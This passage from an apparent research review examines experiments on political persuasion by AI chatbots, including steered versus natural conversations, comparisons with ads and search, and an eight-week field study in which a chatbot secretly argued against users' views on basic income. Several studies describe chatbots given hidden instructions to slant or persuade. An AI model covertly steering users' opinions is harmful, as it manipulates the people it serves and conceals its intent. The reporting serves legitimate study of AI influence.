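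A second experiment, with 5,267 participants, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It covered immigration, transgender people's use of restrooms and the minimum wage. The chatbot again had no advantage, and the advertisements did slightly better on one measure.

By August 2025 the chatbots had pulled ahead. In the first experiment of their 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues tested four newer models on 12,988 people. The models argued for in-state tuition and against a $15 minimum wage. The figures give the percentage-point increase in the share of people who agreed, compared with a control group.

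| Source | In-state tuition for immigrants | Against a $15 minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Campaign advertisement | 13.5 | 5.9 |

The immigration comparison is more reliable than the minimum-wage one, because a technical fault showed people a blank page instead of the minimum-wage advertisement. The researchers therefore took that advertisement's effect from their 2025 experiment and adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. Before the adjustment, the effect was 9.7 points, which would make the chatbots' lead much smaller.

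Two possible reasons for the change since the earlier study are that the models were better and that the chatbots wrote more. They wrote 614 words in the median conversation, compared with fewer than 300 in the 2025 experiments. An advertisement of under a minute contains far less argument than that. The comparison shows that a whole conversation persuades people more than a whole advertisement, but a conversation also takes more of people's attention, which a campaign has to pay for.

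Chen and colleagues ran another experiment in November 2025 with 6,157 people and newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. This time each chatbot argued against the participant's position. Claude models were again the most persuasive and Grok the least. No chatbot in the August experiment had refused to argue its assigned side. A customer can therefore use Claude as an effective advocate despite Anthropic's high scores for even-handedness, and Grok's more openly political reputation does not make it more persuasive.

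Myers and Rosenbluth report a much larger advantage in one of the December 2025 studies, in which a brief conversation with a chatbot was roughly four times as persuasive as television advertisements from recent presidential elections. Chen and colleagues point out that Lin's team, which ran that study, took the effects of advertisements from earlier experiments with different participants and settings. When chatbots and an advertisement on immigration were tested in the same experiment, the average chatbot was about one and a half times as persuasive as the advertisement.

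### Getting voters to talk

The estimate that chatbots can persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for advertising, comes from the 2025 paper. The calculation is simple:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ chance that the person is persuaded

For advertising, Chen and colleagues assumed a cost of 5 cents per view. They started with the 5-point effect that remained in the survey about a month later, then reduced it because people watch advertisements less carefully at home than in a paid study. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how large the real effect would be. The median answer was 14% of the survey effect, but they used the lowest answer, 1%. That gives a 0.0005 chance that a view persuades someone, and a cost of $100 per person persuaded.

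Chen and colleagues made no such reduction for chatbots. A conversation with a paid survey participant cost $2.39, and dividing that by the full effect of 0.05 gives $48 per persuaded voter. If the experts' median of 14% is right, an advertisement persuades a voter for about $7, far less than any of the chatbots. The researchers chose 1% because field studies of campaigns often find minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. But they also say that the survey participants engaged with the chatbot more than people recruited through advertisements did, so the chatbot's effect probably needs reducing too. The claim that chatbots are cheaper is therefore very weak.

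The researchers also tried to recruit people outside a survey. They spent about $200 on Meta advertisements for a conversation with a chatbot and got 55 conversations in which the user wrote anything. When they then offered a dollar for taking part, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement wrote at least two messages. If the chatbot persuaded 5% of those 73, it gained about four supporters. Showing an ordinary political advertisement to the same 8,253 people would also gain about four under the 1% assumption, and about 58 under the experts' median.

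Steered experiments measure the effects of a persuasive conversation once it has started, but more than 99% of the people invited to this trial never had one. The disinformation researcher Ethan Porter told Myers and Rosenbluth that campaigns would struggle to get anyone to talk with such a chatbot outside an experiment. People who bring their own political questions to a chatbot need no invitation, but the chatbot they use is not usually instructed to persuade them.

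## Experiments in which a chatbot answers as it normally would

Two large experiments have tested what happens when people discuss politics with a chatbot that has not been instructed to take a side. In one, opinions did not detectably move toward the model's earlier answers to survey questions. In the other, 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views. Both results can be right, because people can change their minds without moving toward the chatbot's position.

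### Natural and steered conversations compared

Aldahoul and colleagues, who had ranked models from left to right by the models' survey answers, ran an experiment to test whether users adopt those positions. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They recruited 1,523 Americans (610 Democrats, 550 Republicans and 363 independents) through the survey company Prolific. Each participant considered one proposal on each of four issues (gun control, immigration, policing and taxes), which gave 6,072 usable answers.

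For each proposal, a computer randomly assigned the participant to a conversation or to none. Most conversations were with a model from the conservative or liberal end of the ranking on that issue. For gun control, the conservative end included Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the liberal end included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The model had instructions either to argue for its side or to stay on the topic and behave naturally. Some participants instead talked with a Claude model told to present both sides. Participants did not know which model they had or whether it had a side. After three minutes, they chose to support or oppose the proposal.

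The researchers used an odds ratio to compare the answers of people who had talked with conservative-end models and people who had talked with liberal-end models. A ratio of 1 means both groups were equally likely to give the conservative answer, and a ratio above 1 means people moved toward the side of the model they talked with.

| Conversations | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Average shift toward the model's side |
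|---|---|---|
| All, natural and steered | 1.48 (1.28 to 1.72) | +3.5 points |
| Natural only | 0.98 (0.82 to 1.17) | −0.2 points |
| Steered compared with natural | 3.36 (2.46 to 4.61) | +10.6 points |

The steered conversations account for the whole 3.5-point average. The average would have been higher if the researchers had included more of them, so it is a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary use. Steering worked in both directions, though more strongly for the conservative side.

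The experiment also found no general shift to the left. Because most models lean left, they could all have moved people in that direction, and comparing the two ends of the ranking would have missed it. But people who had natural conversations with either group of models answered much like those who had no conversation or a balanced one.

The results did not reliably differ with people's trust in language models, familiarity with them, interest in politics, variety of news sources or belief that chatbots are neutral. People changed their views less when a model argued against their own party, as they did with most human opinion leaders. The researchers had predicted otherwise and want this result replicated before anyone relies on it.

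### How much the null result rules out

Before collecting data, Aldahoul and colleagues chose the smallest effect they would treat as meaningful, an odds ratio of about 1.56 between the two groups. They planned to recruit up to 2,000 people but stopped at about 1,500, because by then the study had almost no chance of finding that natural conversations had an effect.

Based on how odds ratios correspond to percentage points in the table, a ratio of 1.56 is a shift of roughly 4 points, and 1.17, the top of the interval for natural conversations, is a shift of roughly 1.4 points. Aldahoul and colleagues cite earlier estimates that the average campaign advertisement moved vote choice by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race and by 2.3 points in lower-level races in 2018. Policy opinions and votes are different outcomes, but by this standard an ordinary three-minute conversation could still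 be as persuasive as a presidential advertisement, and the experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size.

It is also unclear how much of the models' lean appeared in the natural conversations. The researchers chose the models based on their one-word survey answers, but the models they tested on real users' political questions mostly gave neutral answers. The chat window also suggested asking for an explanation, pros and cons, a debate, or a list of who supports and opposes the proposal. Grok and GPT-4o may give similar lists when asked for the pros and cons of a gun law.

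*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026), a methods paper, explains the general problem.

 

Researchers can use random assignment to measure the effect of giving someone a particular chatbot, but not the effect of what the chatbot then says, because that depends partly on the user. A combative user and a curious one can get very different conversations from the same model. The null result therefore means that being assigned a left-leaning or right-leaning model made no detectable difference. It does not show that people resist slanted answers, and the participants who talked with secretly steered models did not resist them.

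### Chatbots with orders to give opinions

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) is sometimes taken as proof that ordinary chatbots change votes. In this earlier experiment, 695 registered American voters discussed Joe Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo over five exchanges, while another 240 people wrote down their thoughts on the candidates. Compared with the writing group, support for Biden rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. Of the 66 voters who began with no preference, 16 moved to Biden and two to Trump.

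The researchers instructed the models to include their "own subjective thoughts" on both candidates' policies in every reply and to keep that instruction secret, but did not tell them to persuade anyone or to favour Biden. Most chatbots do not volunteer their opinion five times in a row when someone asks about an election. The experiment shows that a model's built-in lean can move voters when the model is instructed to share its opinions, which is consistent with the gap between natural and steered conversations in Aldahoul's results.

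### Chatbots measured against deliberative polls

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) examines whether chatbots change opinions in the same way as careful discussion among citizens. Its standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. A random sample of the public answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts who disagree with one another, and then answers the survey again. The changes in their answers give an idea of what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue properly.

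Using this standard, people can judge a chatbot's influence without agreeing on the right answer to each political question, but they have to accept that deliberative polls are a good way to change minds. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to choose what goes into the briefing materials.

The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Twenty-nine concerned taxes, benefits, energy and voting rules, and 36 concerned how AI chatbots should behave. They recruited 4,088 Americans, who rated proposals on one topic from 0 to 10 before and after a conversation with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed their topic, and the rest, the control group, talked about travel. In the political conversations, the models' only instruction was not to reveal their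 name or maker. These conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. This held for both the political proposals and those about chatbots, and neither result was likely to be due to chance. The travel group showed no such pattern, so answering the survey twice does not explain the result. But nobody in the travel group spent ten minutes thinking about the issue. A group that wrote down its thoughts, like the one in Potter's experiment, would have shown whether people needed the chatbot or just time to think.

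On the 0 to 10 scale, individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points for the political proposals and 1.30 for those about chatbots. These averages count changes in either direction and include the changes people make when they answer the same question twice. Hewitt and colleagues report that ratings changed significantly more in the discussion group than in the travel group, but the travel group's change has not been subtracted from these averages.

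### Similar models, and no narrowing of the party divide

The six models had similar effects. Hewitt and colleagues found a difference between models on only one of 12 topics, targets for greenhouse gas emissions, and it disappeared once they corrected for having run 12 tests. Participants did, however, rate GPT-5 lower than the other models on most measures of quality. Matthews and Williams would expect similar effects if rival companies' chatbots give much the same answers. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

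Another result counts against the idea that chatbots bring people together. In the original deliberative polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points. After the chatbot conversations, it was 0.03 points wider, a change indistinguishable from zero. Burn-Murdoch's formula predicts that a chatbot giving both parties the same answer should shrink the gap by a fifth.

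The overall spread of opinions increased slightly after the conversations, by about 0.1 points in standard deviation, but not reliably more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, since a chatbot is more likely than a group of strangers to agree with its user, but they did not test this. People with different values may also have drawn different conclusions from the same information, as in the model of voting on Utah's marriage amendment.

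### Why the two results can both be right

Suppose four people discuss two proposals with a chatbot and rate each one before and after. In these invented figures, a plus sign means support increased.

| | Rent cap | Ranked-choice voting |
|---|---|---|
| Position the chatbot takes in surveys | Support | Oppose |
| Changes in the four people's ratings | +2, −2, +1, −1 | +2, +1, 0, +1 |
| Average size of change, in either direction | 1.5 | 1.0 |
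| Average change in support | 0 | +1.0 |
| Average movement toward the chatbot's position | 0 | −1.0 |

Everyone changed their rating of the rent cap, but average support stayed the same. The group became more favourable to ranked-choice voting even though the chatbot's survey answers were against it, perhaps because the chatbot explained the system well. Hewitt and colleagues measured the size of individual changes and the average change in support for each proposal. Aldahoul and colleagues measured movement toward the chatbot's position, and would have found none in either case.

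The experiments also differed in several other ways.

| | Aldahoul and colleagues | Hewitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | Gun control, immigration, policing, taxes | Taxes, benefits, energy, voting rules, chatbot behaviour |
| Conversation | Three minutes | Ten minutes on average |
| Opinion measure | Support or oppose, asked once | Rating from 0 to 10, before and after |
| Comparison | No conversation, or a balanced one | A conversation about travel |
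| Models | Chosen for their position on each issue | Six popular models |

Most Americans have heard the party arguments about guns and immigration many times, but far fewer have a settled view on hydrogen fuel or on which sources a chatbot should cite. Under Zaller's model, opinions should change more on the less familiar subjects. The rating scale also picks up smaller changes, such as a move from 7 to 9, that would not turn an "oppose" into a "support". The choice of language models is a less likely explanation, since both experiments included Llama 4 Scout and other models from several of the same companies.

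Hewitt's results suggest that people reconsider their opinions when they talk with a chatbot. That is not enough to make the chatbot an opinion leader, since people could do the same with a good encyclopedia. To connect the two experiments, researchers could check whether average support for each of the 65 proposals moved toward the models' own answer.

### Chatbots compared with web search

People who don't ask a chatbot about an issue may look it up some other way, so *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with search engines. In the experiment, 1,147 British people researched two of four subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy) with a search engine or with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model. Before and after their research, they rated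 their agreement with eight true and eight false statements.

Doing research with a chatbot increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones by almost the same amount as doing it with a search engine. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search engine users. The estimated difference in learning was close to zero, but its uncertainty range was wider than the one the researchers had defined as negligible, so a small difference remains possible.

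After researching a subject, people also agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones, again to a similar extent with either tool. Most models lean in this direction, but the search engine had a similar effect without a chatbot's lean. The facts people found may have favoured progressive positions, or the websites that both tools draw on may lean that way. An experiment that only compares chatbots with search engines cannot detect an influence they share.

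Luettgau and colleagues also gave each of 1,711 people one of three versions of GPT-4o: a normal one, one told to support whatever the user already believed, or one told to argue for a randomly chosen view. Neither set of instructions changed how much people learned. This may not conflict with the steered experiments, because a chatbot that argues for true claims with some users and false ones with others could persuade both groups without changing average knowledge.

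Other experiments support the finding about knowledge. Taylor and Richey found in *AI chatbots and political learning* that Americans who used ChatGPT to look up crime rates or vaccine safety learned more than people with no help, and about as much as people who used Google. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some Californian voters a chatbot with access to the official guide to the state's November 2024 ballot measures, and gave others an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot's users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. However, a test of knowledge can't show whether a chatbot framed an issue one-sidedly.

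### Which facts, and which subjects

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested framing more directly. They had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events: the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, and all were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

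| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |

GPT-4o's ordinary summaries made people's opinions 0.14 standard deviations more liberal than Wikipedia's did. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves five or six people in every hundred across the midpoint. That is well above the roughly 1.4-point effect that Aldahoul's results allow for.

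There are good reasons for the difference. Everyone in Shu's experiment read the same complete text, while Aldahoul's participants could ask for whatever they liked. Few of Shu's readers would have had firm views about a strike in 1919, and the opinion questions followed directly from the summaries. Shu's evidence is fairly fragile because it covers one model and two events, and the effect of the ordinary summaries was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. Still, it is the best sign that a chatbot's choice of facts and emphasis can shift opinion when nobody has told it to take a side.

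None of these experiments tested whether a chatbot's choice of subject affects which issues people consider important, because the researchers chose the topic, gun control or energy. In ordinary use, someone who asks what is wrong with their city might get an answer about crime or housing. King and colleagues showed that news outlets can change what the public discusses just by choosing what to cover. To test whether chatbots can do the same, researchers would have to ask people which problems matter most, as well as which policies they support.

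### Small effects over many conversations

Aldahoul and colleagues point out that people return to the same chatbot again and again, so a shift too small to detect in one conversation might build up. Whether it does depends on how quickly each shift fades. If every conversation moves opinion by the same amount, and a fixed share of the accumulated shift survives until the next one, then over many conversations

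total shift = shift per conversation ÷ (1 − share that survives)

Suppose an ordinary conversation moves someone by 1 point and they discuss the issue once a month. In Hackenburg's steered experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. At that rate, the total shift would never exceed about 1.7 points. If 90% remained each month because the user kept seeing the same framing elsewhere, the total shift would approach 10 points.

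The formula assumes that the chatbot keeps leaning the same way and that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first. Both assumptions are doubtful, since companies update their models and users may get used to the argument. A study of repeated use has to last for weeks, as the field experiment by Velez and colleagues did. Even the steered chatbot in that experiment barely changed opinions.

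## A persuasive chatbot in eight weeks of ordinary use

In August and September 2026, 1,422 American voters used a chatbot that had hidden instructions to argue against their view of one economic policy. Velez and colleagues wanted to know whether steered chatbots are still persuasive when people use them for their own purposes instead of discussing politics in a paid survey. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much.

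### How the experiment worked

The researchers built their own chatbot, with web search, voice and file uploads, and let users choose between DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. For the first four weeks, participants did paid tasks with the chatbot, such as planning trips and checking political claims, to make it as familiar as the one they normally used. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

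The policy was universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. Velez and colleagues expected opinions about it to be easy to change, because politicians seldom discuss it and similar ideas have had support in both parties. It also comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money. AI companies might want to promote it, since a nonprofit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

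The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups.

| Group | People | Chatbot for eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Argued briefly against the user's view of basic income when the subject fitted | Unrelated topic |
| Overt | 632 | Ordinary | Openly argued against the user's view of basic income |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | Unrelated topic |

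Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations on subjects of their choice. In the final survey, they answered three questions about basic income before the conversation and again after it. The first answers measure the covert effect, and the second measure the overt effect.

### How often the subject came up

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to every participant's home screen. By the end 60% had encountered it, a share that would otherwise have taken another 11 weeks to reach.

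Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, or roughly two conversations per person, and clearly argued its assigned side in about half of those. It worked in arguments for basic income more easily than arguments against it.

The chatbot would have had far fewer chances to persuade users on other issues. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, but abortion in only 0.04%. Participants in the covert group averaged about 65 conversations, so a chatbot that discussed abortion only after a user mentioned it could have done so with at most about one user in 40.

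### The covert and overt effects

The 0.034 figure is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes people who never encountered the subject. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069, so it is borderline evidence that covert persuasion had any effect. Velez and colleagues compare the estimate to the effect of a campaign advertisement on how favourably people view a candidate.

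They also treated support for a monthly payment of $1,500 as a vote on a ballot measure. Covert persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the overt conversation moved it by 21 points (interval 17 to 25).

In an earlier test with 1,000 people recruited through Prolific, one conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. The voters in the field experiment moved less, even when the chatbot argued openly. They may be harder to persuade than people who regularly take paid surveys, although the two tests also differed.

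### Why the gap was so large

Being assigned to the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. (This is lower than the 60% exposure figure because some mentions of basic income did not argue that side.) Dividing the average effect by this increase gives the complier effect, an estimate of the effect on people who received an argument because of their assignment:

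complier effect = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

If covert arguments had less effect only because they were rare, each person who received one would have moved as much as people did in the overt conversation. The average effect across the covert group would then have been the overt effect of 0.36 times the 0.51 share who received an argument, or about 0.18. It was actually about a fifth of that. In the terms of Zaller's receive-accept model, rarer reception cut the effect roughly in half, and lower acceptance cut it by another factor of five.

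The factor of five is very uncertain. The interval for the complier effect runs from zero to 0.136, so the true factor could be as low as 2.6 or much higher than five. Similar people readily accepted the arguments in the overt conversation, so the factor doesn't mean that users resisted them. The two treatments differed in what the chatbot wrote and when the researchers measured opinion.

The researchers measured the overt effect within minutes, but many of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Persuasion by chatbots fades. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted 2,782 people five to ten months after they had discussed British policy with a chatbot or a human persuader. The chatbots' effect had fallen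 from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Changes in feelings may fade even faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats felt warmer toward Republicans after a five-minute chat about how Republicans think, but most of the change was gone within a week.

If 40% of the overt effect in the basic income experiment also survived for a month, the tenfold gap divides into three parts.

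| | Effect in standard deviations | Smaller than the row above by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Overt conversation, measured immediately | 0.36 | |
| Overt conversation after a month, if 40% remains | 0.14 | 2.5 |
| Covert arguments, among people who received them because of their assignment | 0.07 | 2 |
| Covert instructions, across everyone assigned to them | 0.034 | 2 |

Fading, a weaker message and rarity matter about equally on these figures. The second row is an assumption because Velez and colleagues never measured how long the overt effect lasted. They cancelled a follow-up planned for four weeks later when the covert effect turned out to be so small.

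The researchers did look for signs that the effect faded in the covert group. Among the 24% of respondents who had a conversation with an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, the average effect was 0.099 standard deviations. Among those with an opening in the previous week, it was 0.059. That pattern fits fading, but the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 11% of the covert group's conversations that had an opening, so most of the 24% probably read nothing about it that day. They were also not a random group, and may have been heavier users or more interested in economics.

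In the typical covert conversation that raised basic income, the chatbot's sentences naming it came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the typical overt one. Length alone probably doesn't explain the difference in persuasion. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues limited a chatbot to human speed and about 55 words per reply instead of 294. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, but the chatbot kept more than two thirds of its persuasive effect. A more likely reason is that the covert argument was an aside. Someone asking for help with a budget has little reason to think about a sentence on basic income, or to raise an objection that the chatbot could answer.

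Results for supporters and opponents of basic income also suggest that the covert message was weak. In the overt conversation, supporters moved 0.42 standard deviations and opponents 0.22. With the covert chatbot, supporters moved only 0.022 and opponents 0.057. Supporters received the covert arguments against basic income, which were less frequent and often began by acknowledging its benefits. If stubbornness were the obstacle, supporters should have moved less than opponents in both cases. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and the covert figures are imprecise.

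People who received more covert arguments did not change their opinions detectably more. To test this fairly, the researchers used conversations from before the experiment to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. In the covert group, the third with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the third with the fewest had 0.78, but the effect on opinion was no larger for people with more predicted openings. However, the average of 1.2 persuasive conversations per person moved opinion by only 0.034, or about 0.03 per conversation. If every conversation had the same effect, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 further than the bottom third. The experiment could not reliably detect a difference that small, so repetition may have helped a little.

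### A slant on a subject that users were discussing

A side experiment in July 2026 came closer to consulting an opinion leader. Velez and colleagues randomly gave the 4,423 enrolled participants one of two versions of the chatbot. When social media came up, one version argued that it was good for mental health and the other gave a balanced account. The researchers then paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, without telling them about the slant.

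People with the slanted version viewed social media 0.17 standard deviations more favourably. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for several more weeks and was indistinguishable from zero after nine weeks. A hidden slant can therefore have a clear effect when the user is already discussing the subject, and some of the effect can last more than a month.

The slant mostly changed factual beliefs. People who used the slanted version were less likely to agree that heavy social media use harms young people, or that scientists consider social media harmful. The belief about scientists was still about 0.1 standard deviations lower after eight weeks. But support for a government ban on social media for children under 16 did not detectably change, even in the first survey.

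The experiment compared the slanted chatbot with a balanced one, so it measured the effect of the slant separately from the effect of discussing social media. But the researchers had not preregistered the experiment, and the slant was deliberate and one-sided. An unsteered chatbot's lean is usually much milder, which may be why Aldahoul and colleagues detected no effect from that lean.

### What users noticed

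People in the covert group rated the chatbot 0.13 standard deviations higher than the control group did on "trying to persuade" them, and 0.12 higher on seeming biased. Their willingness to keep using it and to recommend it to a friend were each 0.11 standard deviations lower. They trusted it about as much as other participants did and sent about as many messages. But the researchers were paying them for ten conversations a week, so the experiment can't show whether dissatisfied customers would leave.

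Part of this reaction may come from the study's consent form, which mentioned that participants might encounter persuasive content. Suspicion of bias can put people off. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a strong warning that the model was biased made people 0.20 standard deviations less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

Users noticed the overt conversation far more, rating it 1.28 standard deviations more biased than a chat about an unrelated topic. But it also persuaded them far more. For each unit of persuasion, the two methods produced almost the same amount of perceived bias:

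- covert: 0.12 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 3.5
- overt: 1.28 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 3.6

The comparison is rough because one set of ratings covers eight weeks of use and the other covers a single chat. Still, it provides no evidence that hiding the persuasion did less damage to the chatbot's reputation relative to its persuasive effect.

Velez and colleagues also tested whether arguing harder would make the chatbot less appealing. For 437 messages that users had sent to the covert chatbot, they generated the replies an openly persuasive chatbot would have given. A separate AI model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher. The two kinds of reply scored about the same when the openly persuasive one did not mention basic income. These scores are only predictions, but they suggest that users would dislike the advocacy itself.

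### What a more determined company could do

Persuasion was easier in the experiment than it would be for a company because the researchers chose a little-discussed issue, paid people to keep talking to the chatbot, and added features that steered users toward economics. On abortion or a presidential election, users would have firmer opinions, and the chatbot would probably have fewer chances to bring up each issue.

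Other features made persuasion harder. The chatbot could argue only once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and a second AI model deleted some closing paragraphs where the mention seemed forced. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could also train the model to persuade and feed it slanted sources when it searches the web. A company would also have far longer than four weeks to earn its users' trust.

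By a rough calculation, if a company got at least one covert argument to every user, and everyone responded as the compliers did, the average effect would double to about 0.07 standard deviations. If training to persuade increased that effect by half, as it did for a small model in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the total would be about 0.1, still less than a third of the overt effect. Leading commercial models gained much less from such training, so even 0.1 may be too high. The calculation leaves out the effects of slanted sources and years of trust, which nobody has tested in a comparable experiment.

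Another limit is that the sample did not represent registered voters in the three states. Registered Democrats made up 51% of participants but 39% of all registered voters, while Republicans made up 16% of participants but 31% of voters. Participants were also more likely to have voted in 2024. If politically engaged people are the hardest to persuade, as Zaller's model implies, the effect on a typical user might be somewhat larger.

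The social media result of 0.17 is a better guide than 0.034 to a chatbot that leans one way whenever people ask it about politics, because the social media users were already discussing the subject. This holds at least when the slant is strong.

### Trust and influence over time

Earlier experiments did not settle whether small shifts build up over many conversations. In seven weekly surveys during the field experiment, the difference in opinion between the covert group and the others stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 standard deviations and showed no upward trend. This is fairly weak evidence against a build-up, because two thirds of the covert group had not encountered basic income by the end of week five.

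People do seem to grow more receptive to a chatbot's advice in general as they use it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss their personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, one had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and one had no information about the user. With all three, participants felt closer to the chatbot each day, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice.

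Surprisingly, neither personalised version increased closeness or perceived competence more than the ordinary one did. On the first day, people were less willing to take advice from the personalised versions than from the ordinary one, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations, though the gap later narrowed for the version with the questionnaire. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone too soon may feel intrusive. The version with memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so its lower result that day may have come from its instructions.

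After five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for personal advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Being the source people turn to is a large part of being an opinion leader. But every participant had all five conversations, so the study had no comparison group without repeated exposure, and some of the daily increase could have come from participants getting used to the task. The study also didn't measure political opinions.

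Velez and colleagues partly tested whether such trust carries over to politics. The covert effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who had trusted the chatbot before the experiment and 0.021 among those who had not. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

Few other studies follow political opinion over repeated conversations. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected four weekly conversations from each of 770 Italians, who discussed climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics with the same model each time. Researchers can use the data to see whether people report changing their minds more or less over the weeks. But the study had no comparison group without conversations, and fewer than a third of the 2,644 people who registered are in the data. The companies that run chatbots have much better records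 of long-term use, but *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of research on repeated use of AI, notes that a large proportion of such data is private.

Social media is a useful comparison because researchers have tested several weeks of exposure to political content that users did not ask for. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, seven weeks of the algorithmic one moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but party loyalty did not change. The shift in views was more than three times the covert chatbot's effect.

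The algorithm promoted conservative posts and showed fewer from traditional news outlets. It also led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the algorithm was turned off. This may be why switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. A feed can show users political posts every time they open it, while the covert chatbot could add only a sentence or two, and only when a user asked a suitable question.

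## Whether people follow the chatbot or its arguments

A party leader's endorsement can sway supporters who never hear the leader's reasons. Researchers have found little sign that a chatbot's endorsement sways people's political views in the same way, partly because they have hardly ever tested one without arguments attached. An argument is usually no more persuasive when people think it comes from a chatbot than when they think it comes from a person. It is less persuasive when they learn that the chatbot favours the other party or was instructed to change their minds.

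### Separating the source from the argument

A researcher could test whether people follow a chatbot even when it gives no arguments by showing them a recommendation on a rent cap, with no reasons attached, and telling different people that it came from a chatbot, a party leader, an economist or a journalist. If the recommendation changed people's views about as much when attributed to the chatbot as when attributed to the party leader, the chatbot would be working as a cue.

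Experiments like this are very rare, and the nearest ones are not about policy. Lu, Li and colleagues gave people an AI's verdict on whether news was credible while peers and "experts" were also influencing them. Accurate verdicts made people better at judging whether news was true and less inclined to share false news. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people classified emotional expressions. The researchers swapped the labels so that some people thought an AI was a person and others thought a person was an AI. How far people followed the judgements they were shown depended on both the judgements themselves and who they believed had made them.

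An AI's verdict can therefore have some influence even without reasons. But a verdict on a news story is right or wrong, so people can learn from experience whether to rely on it. Learning this is much harder when the AI gives advice on policies such as rent caps. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) compare AI with journalists in a partisan setting, but they study which news people choose, not whose position they adopt.

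### The same argument under different labels

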